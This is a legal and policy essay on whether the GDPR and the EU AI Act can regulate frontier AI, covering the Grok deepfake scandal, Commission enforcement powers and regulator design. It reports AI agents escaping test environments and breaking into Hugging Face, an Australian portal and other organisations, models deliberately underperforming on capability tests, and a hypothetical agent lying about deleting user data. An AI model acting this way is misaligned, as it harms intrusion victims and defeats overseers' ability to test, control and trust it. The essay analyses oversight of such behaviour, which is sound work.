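The Grok episode is the best test so far of whether privacy law can deal with a dangerous product feature. The fullest account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which applies Canada's private-sector privacy law. In July 2025 xAI introduced an image model that kept edited faces closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Users soon found that they could get Grok to produce sexualised images of real people by using innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss".

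The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the number. X and xAI said they began investigating on 28 December. They did not block these requests to the public @Grok account until 8 January, or in the rest of the service until 14 January.

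European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that governments responded to the deepfakes with an EU investigation under the Digital Services Act, a British privacy inquiry, a French raid on X's Paris offices, and bans in Indonesia and Malaysia. On 17 February the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a large-scale inquiry into X's Irish company, covering the principles of processing, the legal basis, data protection by design and the impact assessment. The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision yet.

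Canada's commissioner finished his investigation in under five months. His findings don't bind anyone in Europe, but he addressed questions that the DPC also faces. He held that a fake image of an identifiable person is that person's personal information, even though what it shows never happened. X and xAI argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for the images. He rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

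The GDPR exempts people's purely personal activities, but not the companies that provide the means for them. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held in Russmedia (C-492/23) that an online marketplace was a controller for the personal data in its users' advertisements, one of which falsely offered a woman's sexual services. X would therefore find it hard to argue that only its users were controllers. It might have a better argument about which company is responsible. The "Edit Image" button sent people to a separate website that xAI runs, while the Irish inquiry concerns Grok's functions within X.

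The commissioner also found that the companies had assessed the risks badly. X had assessed the earlier image model but did not update the assessment for its replacement until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had considered that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated occasional sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. It had not considered that large numbers of users might make them. It also had not assessed the @Grok account separately, arguing that the account involved no new data processing. The commissioner disagreed because @Grok posted its images publicly.

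Canada's privacy commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. That would have helped, but the companies refused, saying they had added better filters and limited what non-paying users could generate. "I can't force them to do it," the commissioner said (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). He cannot issue fines or binding orders. The DPC can do both, and in 2024 it used an urgent court application to stop X's training within weeks. This time it opened an inquiry after the worst of the episode had passed.

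The EU has since banned the practice directly. The new provisions of the AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that they cover systems designed to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. The ban explicitly requires such measures, a duty that a regulator using the GDPR has to derive from general rules about data.

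In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that Europe needed another rule. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act had assessed Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse images on X a "low risk item". Her criticism also applies to privacy law, which likewise relied on companies to assess their own products. In both cases, the companies underestimated the danger.

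### Agents that attack other systems

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It found that the agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during a test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports both disclosures and the European Commission's inquiries under the AI Act.

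Under the GDPR, an intrusion is a personal data breach only if it affects personal data. The organisation that controls the data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people concerned. If an AI agent copied European customers' records from a company, the company would have to tell its authority roughly how many people were affected, what the likely consequences were and what it was doing in response.

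The developer whose agent broke in has no such duty for the victim's records, because it is neither their controller nor a contractor handling them on the victim's behalf. This rule also does not require the developer to tell the victim. The 72 hours start only when the victim finds out, which may take months if the developer says nothing.

An Australian incident illustrates the gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of a health statistics portal in June (18 June, according to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese). OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the model saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese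 says the model also wrote files to an internal server, but investigators have not yet confirmed this. Neither side has found evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government regarded a model's intrusion into the portal as serious enough to call it a hack. If the same thing had happened to a European statistics office, the GDPR would probably not have required anyone to report it. The intrusion involved aggregate statistics, which are not normally personal data, and file names, which usually aren't either. It was worrying because a model had entered a system without permission, regardless of what data the system held.

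An attack by an AI agent can fall under the GDPR because of its consequences. If an agent locked a hospital out of its patient records, this would be a personal data breach even if the agent copied nothing, because losing access to personal data counts as a breach. If it shut down a water pumping station whose control system held no personal data, there would be no breach under the GDPR.

If an agent brings a victim's personal data back into the developer's logs, the developer is storing that data and needs a legal basis. The defence that it never decided to collect the data becomes weak once it finds the data and keeps it. Regulators also seem unlikely to accept the agent's independence as an excuse. Richard Nevinson of the privacy regulator in Britain, where the law closely follows the GDPR, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes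 from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

If a model leaves its test environment and steals personal records, a data protection authority could order the developer to delete them, and perhaps fine the developer. Neither measure would make the next test environment more secure. In a breach notification, the developer doesn't have to explain why the model left its environment, or say whether it has other models that would do the same.

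### Biological weapons and deceptive models

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily, and the chatbot explains. The developer is processing personal data (the user's account and question), but the danger comes from the information about the virus, which is not personal data. A developer with a valid legal basis, a clear privacy notice and a working opt-out could provide the same answer without breaching the GDPR. Ordering the developer to delete the conversation would destroy evidence without reducing the danger.

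A regulator has slightly more grounds to act on the training data, because scientific papers include their authors' names, which are personal data. If a developer had trained a model unlawfully on personal data, an authority might order it to delete the model, which would remove the model's knowledge about viruses as a side effect. But the developer could mask the authors' names and train a new model with the same capability on the same papers. A specialised model trained only on virus genomes and protein structures might involve no personal data, although it could be more useful than a chatbot to someone making a biological weapon.

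Deception by AI models is even further outside the GDPR's scope. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that several models deliberately did badly at multiplication after reading that high scores would lead their developer to remove the skill. This is alarming for developers, who rely on tests to find out what a model can do. But a multiplication test contains no personal data, so there is no controller and no one whose rights the GDPR protects.

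The GDPR would apply if a model deceived its developer about personal data. For example, an agent might report that it had deleted a user's emails but keep a copy. The developer would still be responsible for the copy, since it must be able to prove that it complies with the GDPR. A fine would be less certain, because an authority has to show that the developer was at fault, and the developer might argue that the model had evaded reasonable checks.

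### The case for a wide reach

Supporters of a wider reading can start from Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", not only to their privacy. The law's recitals, which explain its purpose, include physical harm among the damage that processing can cause. Under guidelines that the European authorities adopted in 2017, "rights and freedoms" mainly covers privacy and data protection, but also other rights such as free speech and freedom from discrimination. The right to life is also a fundamental right, so a company that trains a model on personal data should arguably assess whether the model could lead to deaths.

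If a company's data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce, Article 36 of the GDPR requires it to consult the authority before it starts processing the data. The authority then has eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases, and can use any of its powers, including a ban. On a generous reading, the GDPR has since 2018 included a procedure for reviewing dangerous AI models before they are trained.

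However, Article 35 is narrower about what the company must assess, which is the effect of the processing "on the protection of personal data" and the risks to the people whose data it uses. A web-scale training set contains data about a large share of the public, so supporters could reply that these people and the potential victims of an attack are largely the same. But they would also have to show that the risk comes from processing personal data, which is hard if a model would be just as dangerous with every name removed from its training set.

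Grok meets this causal test because it harmed people by processing their photographs. xAI's impact assessment covered blackmail and misinformation as well as confidentiality, so the company already uses these assessments to consider misuse. Impact assessments can therefore cover some harms beyond privacy, as long as someone's data is part of how the harm happens.

The fairness principle gives regulators even more discretion. Article 5 requires companies to process personal data fairly but does not define "fairly". Under the Board's guidance, processing is unfair if it is unjustifiably detrimental, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. An authority could apply this to a companion chatbot that uses a lonely person's confessions to keep them talking, even if that person had agreed to a clear privacy notice. But companies owe this duty only to the people whose data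 they process, so it would be hard to argue that a developer treats its users unfairly because its model can provide dangerous information about viruses.

The most ambitious argument, made by Purtova (2018) in *The law of everything*, is that almost all information may come to qualify as personal data. Most critics of the definition had focused on identifiability, since better technology makes it easier to work out whom data describes, and anonymous data can therefore become personal even if the data itself stays the same. Purtova adds that the information must also "relate to" a person, and that the European authorities had read this to include information that someone uses to evaluate or influence a person, or that is likely to affect them. In a city full of sensors, even rainfall data could qualify, because it would relate to the people in a street if the city used it to predict how they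 would behave and manage them accordingly.

Purtova welcomes the broad definition of personal data for now but expects it to make the GDPR unworkable, since the law attaches the same demanding duties to almost all such data. Because people ignore laws they can't obey, she compares the result to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's tale of a king who makes it a crime to cough or sneeze in his presence. She would eventually drop the distinction between personal and other data, so that all processing triggers some protection, and scale the duties accordingly.

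A later commentary, *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023), replies that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless. The Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB has since lent this view some support. Purtova's argument would also help less with AI safety than its scope suggests. Even if a virus genome counted as personal data, the developer would have to have a legal basis, inform people and keep the data accurate and secure, none of which would make the genome itself less dangerous.

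### What the remedies leave unchanged

The GDPR does not cover anonymous models, but few large chatbots are likely to qualify as anonymous, so in practice this limit matters less than what the law requires. The GDPR does not require developers to find out what a model can do. The closest duty is in Article 32, which requires companies to test the measures that keep personal data secure. A developer can meet that duty without checking whether the model can write working malware or explain how to culture a pathogen.

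The usual remedies also fail to address risks that do not involve personal data. Changes such as OpenAI's revised help page and LinkedIn's data filters may protect people without making the models any less capable, which is usually what a privacy regulator wants. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would need to ask for other measures, such as limits on which systems an agent can reach or a delay until the developer has finished its tests.

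A ban on processing, like Italy's against ChatGPT in 2023, would be strong enough for any of these risks. But the GDPR requires each measure to be necessary and proportionate for securing compliance with the GDPR itself. If an authority banned a model over a defective privacy notice when its real concern was pathogens, a court would probably annul the ban. Even if the court upheld it, the developer could get the ban lifted by fixing the notice.

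### When privacy duties get in the way of safety work

Privacy law can also make some AI risks worse. Developers look for misuse by monitoring conversations and keeping records of them. The GDPR requires them to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Someone planning an attack might divide a dangerous task into dozens of harmless-looking questions and spread them over several months. A developer that deletes every conversation after 30 days may never see the pattern.

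Data protection law gives companies more room to keep records of chatbot use than critics sometimes suggest. It sets no fixed time limit, so how long the records can be kept depends on why they are kept. The recitals recognise network security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Preventing serious misuse of a chatbot would very probably qualify too. A user's objection to the monitoring would probably fail, because otherwise anyone planning an attack could opt out.

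A developer might sensibly scan every conversation automatically, delete most of them quickly, and keep the suspicious ones under pseudonyms for perhaps two years, with only a small team able to read them. It would have to document why it needed two years instead of six months. This is extra work, but a developer that can't explain why it is keeping conversations may not need to keep them.

Sensitive data causes a more serious problem. A filter for biological misuse has to scan people's chatbot conversations about their infections and medicines, because these resemble the conversations it is meant to detect. Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests, and a company can use its exception for substantial public interest only if EU or national law provides a basis. Article 10 similarly restricts private records of criminal offences, which could affect a developer's list of users it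 suspects of planning a crime. Lawmakers could solve both problems with a short provision that lets developers screen for defined catastrophic risks under strict safeguards.

The DPC's statement that training on private communications breaks the law may also make it harder to detect attacks on AI agents. Criminals can hide instructions in an email to make an agent forward someone's files, and the obvious way to train a detector is on real emails that contain such attacks. As worded, the statement covers a safety detector as much as a commercial chatbot. Developers could instead use artificial emails, or messages that both sender and recipient have volunteered, but these may be less varied than real attacks. It would help if the DPC clarified whether it meant to include detectors.

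Privacy regulators sometimes want more monitoring. Canada's privacy commissioner told X and xAI to check regularly for sexualised deepfakes that had got past their filters, and to do so "in a privacy protective manner". The companies agreed. He had also asked how many harmful images the separate Grok app had produced, but xAI had no reliable way of counting them, which made it harder for him to protect people's privacy.

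Some safeguards against misuse reduce users' privacy. xAI limited how much people could use Grok without logging in, partly so that it could trace misuse to an account and ban that account. This makes abuse riskier for the abuser, but a person who wants to ask an embarrassing medical question also has to identify themselves. Neither preventing abuse nor protecting privacy should automatically take priority. A privacy authority is well placed to notice the loss of privacy, but it has less expertise in judging how many attacks the login requirement prevents.

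A data protection authority can fine a developer for keeping too many conversations, but it is unlikely to fine one for missing an attack that records kept for longer would have revealed. A cautious company lawyer will therefore tend to recommend deletion, even where the law allows the company to keep the data.

### The dispute over single-purpose regulators

This imbalance fits a broader complaint by the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz. In *The EDPB’s AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, he argues that privacy authorities have immense power over many areas of life but no strongly enforced duty to care about the consequences. Under the GDPR, data protection is not an absolute right, and authorities must balance it against other rights. Barczentewicz thinks they acknowledge this in public but largely ignore it in practice, expecting companies to speak for the competing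 interests. He argues that companies do so only when it suits them, and that a large firm may even welcome strict privacy rules that keep out smaller rivals.

He is mainly concerned with economic growth and free expression, but his argument applies at least as well to safety. The people an attack might harm are not parties to a case about how long a developer keeps its logs. The developer may raise their interests, but it also has commercial reasons to keep the data, so a regulator has some reason to be suspicious.

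Barczentewicz suggests that governments could give enforcement to officials who answer to voters, or let only authorities with a much broader mandate impose fines. Alternatively, privacy regulators could keep their present mandate but have to persuade an ordinary court before punishing anyone. He also wants regulators to publish safe harbours, conditions under which they promise not to take action. A safe harbour for misuse logs would be a modest first step and would not require changing the GDPR.

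On 16 July 2024 the European Data Protection Board called on EU governments to put data protection authorities in charge of supervising high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. According to Law Society Gazette's *Give data watchdogs key AI role* (2024), the Board cited the authorities' experience of writing guidance and enforcing the law on AI, and asked for more staff and money for the work. Lawyers at Matheson warned that a bigger role would demand considerable resources from Ireland's Data Protection Commission in particular.

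The Board's argument is good for the high-risk AI systems it had in mind. Under the AI Act, these include software that sorts job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, which can hardly work without personal data. Privacy authorities have years of practice in assessing whether such decisions are fair. But the Board claimed experience of AI only "with respect to the processing of personal data". That experience is much less relevant to cyberattacks or pathogens, so the Board's argument does not extend to judging a frontier model's most dangerous abilities.

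Barczentewicz's description of the authorities also seems too sweeping. The DPC allowed Meta and LinkedIn to train on members' data without asking for consent, which a regulator that cared only about maximising privacy would be unlikely to do. His reforms also carry risks. A regulator that answers to ministers could come under pressure to protect a country's largest employers, which is a particular concern in Ireland. One that had to go to court first could still act quickly, as the DPC did against X in 2024, but only if the judges treated the case as urgent. Canada's privacy regulator already lacks the power to issue orders, and X and xAI cooperated with it on many points but kept the image tool running.

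The French government has proposed dividing enforcement of the AI Act's bans by type of harm. Under the plan, which was still before parliament when Picart-Cartron (2026) described it in *AI and Personal Data Regulation*, the CNIL would enforce the bans on practices such as building facial recognition databases and inferring workers' emotions. A consumer protection agency and the media regulator would share the rest. Picart-Cartron notes that privacy authorities exist mainly to protect fundamental rights, while the AI Act's supervisors treat AI as a product on a market. The same system can fall under both, so its developer may have to answer to two regulators with different aims. That seems reasonable for a chatbot that leaks medical records and also explains how to make a pathogen, since each regulator would work on the problem it understands.

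## Who else can act against a frontier model in Europe?

The European Commission is responsible for most of the risks that the GDPR leaves out. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents from the developers of the most capable models, test those models, order them off the market and fine the companies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, does this work under the AI Act. No national authority shares the task, so a developer answers to the same body wherever its European office is, even if it has none.

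### Which models the rules cover

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use, with stricter rules for software that ranks job applicants than for a spam filter. This approach works badly for a model that can do both. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by capability.

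Every developer of such a model has to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need less than twelve days for that.

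A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because it has very many users.

Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small but dangerous model trained on virus genomes could fall far below the threshold, and it might not count as general-purpose.

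### What developers have to do

Article 55 of the AI Act sets four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion. The GDPR has no equivalent of the duty to evaluate.

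The law states these duties briefly and in general terms, so independent experts drew up a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks that a signatory must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept. It then tests the model and sends the AI Office a report on the results.

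The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about its model's intrusion. If a similar intrusion in Europe counted as a serious breach, a signatory would have to report it to the AI Office within five days.

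Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has the same legal duties but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

The code also does not give signatories full legal protection, so they could in theory follow it and still break the law. Only official European standards can create a presumption that a developer complies with the Act, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

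### The Commission's powers

The Commission normally starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers do not show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

For these evaluations, the Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it, under the implementing rules published on EUR-Lex. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise learn which dangerous questions they ask and train the model to pass.

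If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. Before ordering measures, it may open a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. This dialogue would resemble the DPC's supervision engagements, except that the Commission can make the commitments legally binding.

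The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion, compared with €2 billion under the GDPR's upper tier. The grounds for a fine are breaking the developer's duties, giving false information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure the Commission has ordered. Appeals go to the EU courts in Luxembourg, so they would avoid the Irish procedural disputes that delay the DPC's fines, though a large developer could still litigate for years.

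People outside the AI Office can also send it information. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, describes a complaint form for the public, a separate procedure for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. The whistleblower channel may matter most, because few people outside a developer would know that a model had misbehaved in a private test.

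There is one large gap for now, because developers have until August 2027 to bring into line any models they placed on the European market before 2 August 2025.

### The same enforcer for every developer

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. A developer from outside the EU has to appoint a representative there, as it does under the GDPR, but the choice of country doesn't affect who supervises it. Under the GDPR, OpenAI deals with Ireland's regulator, Mistral presumably with France's, and DeepSeek with all 30, while all three deal with the Commission under the AI Act. Moving a company's decision-makers to another country in the middle of a case would not change its supervisor under the Act.

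In 2026 legislators extended this arrangement from models to many of the products built on them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, Parliament approved the changes on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the new powers applied from 2 August. The AI Office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. This would cover ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the AI Office also supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines.

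National authorities remain responsible for some of these systems, including AI in regulated products and AI that the police, border agencies, financial institutions or courts use. The new *Article 75c* sets out how the AI Office decides that a company has broken the rules on AI systems, and gives the Office five years to enforce a final decision.

Authority over Grok, for example, remains divided between the Commission and the DPC. The Commission supervises the model and its use within X under the AI Act, and X itself under the Digital Services Act. The DPC still decides whether X may train Grok on Europeans' posts. A developer therefore answers to both regulators, but only the DPC's role depends on where the developer's European managers work.

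A single enforcer can't solve every problem of regulating foreign developers. If a developer has no money or staff in Europe, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine. An order to withdraw one of DeepSeek's published models would also leave other companies' copies running.

### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The DPC could not have sent such a letter to most of them in the role of lead authority.

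OpenAI and Anthropic then attracted closer attention because their agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both accounts may be true if the notification came after the post.

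By 9 October the Commission had demanded explanations from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission also asked about external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

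The Commission was still not satisfied in November. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which a data protection authority could hardly have done.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies. Neither company has been found to have broken the AI Act.

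### Does testing fall outside the law?

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report on the legal dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

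An anonymous Commission official accepted that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the EU has already passed one.

The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission better support, because it requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the Commission could not act on anything that happens before release. Scannell's side could answer that developers keep changing models after release, and that the word covers those later changes.

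Another possible route is through "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world, but this definition fits a planned experiment much better than an accident.

The Commission's safest case would concern the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. It could examine whether the companies' risk assessments and security for those models were adequate, and use the escapes as evidence that they were not. This would fit Bloomberg's account, in which the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the failure would have to concern a model on the market, and securing a released model doesn't require the same measures as testing an unreleased one.

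The two cases may also turn out differently. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission has been asking whether any of the organisations Anthropic's model entered were based there. If none were, the argument that the incident affected the EU market would be much weaker.

If the courts accept the defence, the Commission will have no power over a model before its release, however much damage the model does by then. Legislators would have to amend the Act to change that, and developers would have some reason to do their riskiest work before release. If the courts reject the defence, the Commission will have to say how far it may look into ordinary research. Researchers have a fair interest in knowing that a failed experiment on a closed network won't lead to an investigation.

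### The AI Office's staff

Even a clear legal power is of little use without staff to exercise it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit in late July.

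That is little more than one evaluator for each company that received the August requests. Not all of those companies build models with systemic risk, so there are more evaluators per frontier developer than this ratio suggests. But each large developer releases several models a year, and a serious test of one model for biological, cyber and control risks can occupy a whole team.

The DPC has about twice as many staff as the AI Office, but the DPC's staff know far more about legal bases and privacy notices than about biology or network intrusion. Forty specialists are probably more useful than several hundred data protection lawyers for judging a model's dangerous abilities.

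The AI Office can also draw on outsiders. A scientific panel of independent experts advises it and can formally alert it to a systemic risk, which may trigger an evaluation. In October the panel warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. In July Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised a call for extra evaluation capacity, which she wants working by 2027 (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

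The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy non-profits, argued in an open letter reported by Uuk that this is not enough. The strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. Their case for verification is strong, because the companies behind Grok rated sexualised deepfakes a low risk in a privacy assessment, and a developer could misjudge the danger of a cyberattack just as badly.

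The 2026 amendments require the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and money, according to a European Parliament summary. The summary gives no figures, so what counts as adequate can be disputed in each budget.

### What data protection authorities keep

The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. National data protection authorities keep all their powers over how a developer uses personal data, even if the AI Office is examining the same model for other reasons. The Commission can't tell the DPC to drop or speed up the Grok inquiry.

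Article 74 of the AI Act also requires each country to make its data protection authority, or another equally independent body, the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI systems that the police, border agencies and courts use, and for those meant to influence elections. The authority checks whether a system meets the rules and can order it off the market. Most of these rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the 2026 amendments postponed them, partly to allow for late technical standards.

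This is much less than the Board asked for in 2024, when it wanted data protection authorities in charge of most high-risk systems. It also does not cover frontier models themselves. If a police force used software built on a frontier model to assess evidence, a data protection authority might supervise the software, but the AI Office would still supervise the model.

The outline of Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, which the government published in February 2026, relies on existing regulators for each sector, including the DPC, and creates a national AI office to coordinate them. That office would have the same name as the Commission's but no authority over general-purpose models. The arrangements were still taking shape in May, when a panel at a Dublin conference discussed Ireland's "emerging supervisory architecture", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers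 will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026).

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance. The delay affects software for employers and police forces more than frontier models, whose supervisor does not depend on national governments.

### When two regulators examine the same conduct

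A developer might face contradictory demands. For example, the AI Office might want it to keep logs of suspicious conversations for longer than the DPC thinks the GDPR allows. The AI Act does not settle which regulator prevails.

The best guide is the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). Germany's competition authority had found that Meta abused its market power, partly because its data practices broke the GDPR. Meta argued that only data protection authorities could decide whether they did. The Court held that a competition authority may consider the GDPR when it needs to, but must cooperate with the data protection authorities.

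The court said that the competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or a court has already ruled on the conduct. If so, it can't contradict that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If the position is unclear, or the data protection authority is investigating, the competition authority must consult it. If the data protection authority has no objection or doesn't answer within a reasonable time, the competition authority can continue.

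The judgment concerned a national regulator, so it is unclear how it applies to the Commission. But the court based it on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, which binds the EU's institutions as well as its members. The AI Office would therefore be wise to consult the DPC about the logs before ordering anything. The last step also keeps a slow privacy regulator from blocking an urgent safety case by not replying.

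### Four designs compared

In Europe, a national lead authority now regulates AI developers on personal data, and the Commission regulates them on systemic risk. Brito Bastos and Pałka have proposed moving GDPR cases about services used throughout Europe to a central EU authority. Legislators could also create an independent EU agency for frontier AI.

| Design | Speed | Expertise | Legal reach | Independence | Sensitivity to headquarters |
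|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National lead authority | Weeks for some informal changes; years for large inquiries | Strong on personal data, weak on dangerous capabilities | Personal data | Protected by law, but one government appoints and funds it | High |
| Central GDPR authority | No objections from other national authorities; appeals remain | Could pool privacy specialists from every country | Personal data | Would depend less on any one country | None for Europe-wide cases |
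| European Commission | First requests within a month; no decisions yet | Small technical team | Systemic risks; disputed before release | Political body with other interests | None |
| Independent EU agency | Years to set up | Could recruit specialists and keep them | Whatever its founding law covered | Potentially the strongest | None |

A central GDPR authority would resolve critics' main complaint about Ireland, because no single country would control the largest cases. But it would have the GDPR's limits as well as its powers. It would also save less time than its supporters might hope, because the LinkedIn case ran for almost six years before any other authority saw a draft.

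Of the existing bodies, the Commission has the widest legal reach and the least independence. Virkkunen is responsible for Europe's "technological sovereignty" as well as for enforcing the AI Act, and the AI Office both promotes AI innovation and supervises it. The Commission is also investigating two of America's most important AI companies while negotiating with the US government, which has resisted its push for global AI rules. A company could reasonably suspect that trade influenced a fine, or the lack of one, though none of this proves that politics will decide those cases.

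The same weakness makes it hard to put the Commission in charge of enforcing the GDPR. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and the Court of Justice has interpreted that independence strictly. No such requirement covers AI safety, which is partly why legislators could let the Commission supervise general-purpose models.

An independent agency would avoid much of the political difficulty, but it would take years to set up. The EU passed the law creating its new anti-money-laundering authority in 2024, and that authority will not start supervising financial companies directly until 2028. On the same schedule, an AI agency approved in 2027 would start supervising companies directly in 2031, when today's frontier models will be long out of date. EU case law also limits how much discretion legislators can give an agency, and deciding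 whether a model is too dangerous to sell requires a lot of it.

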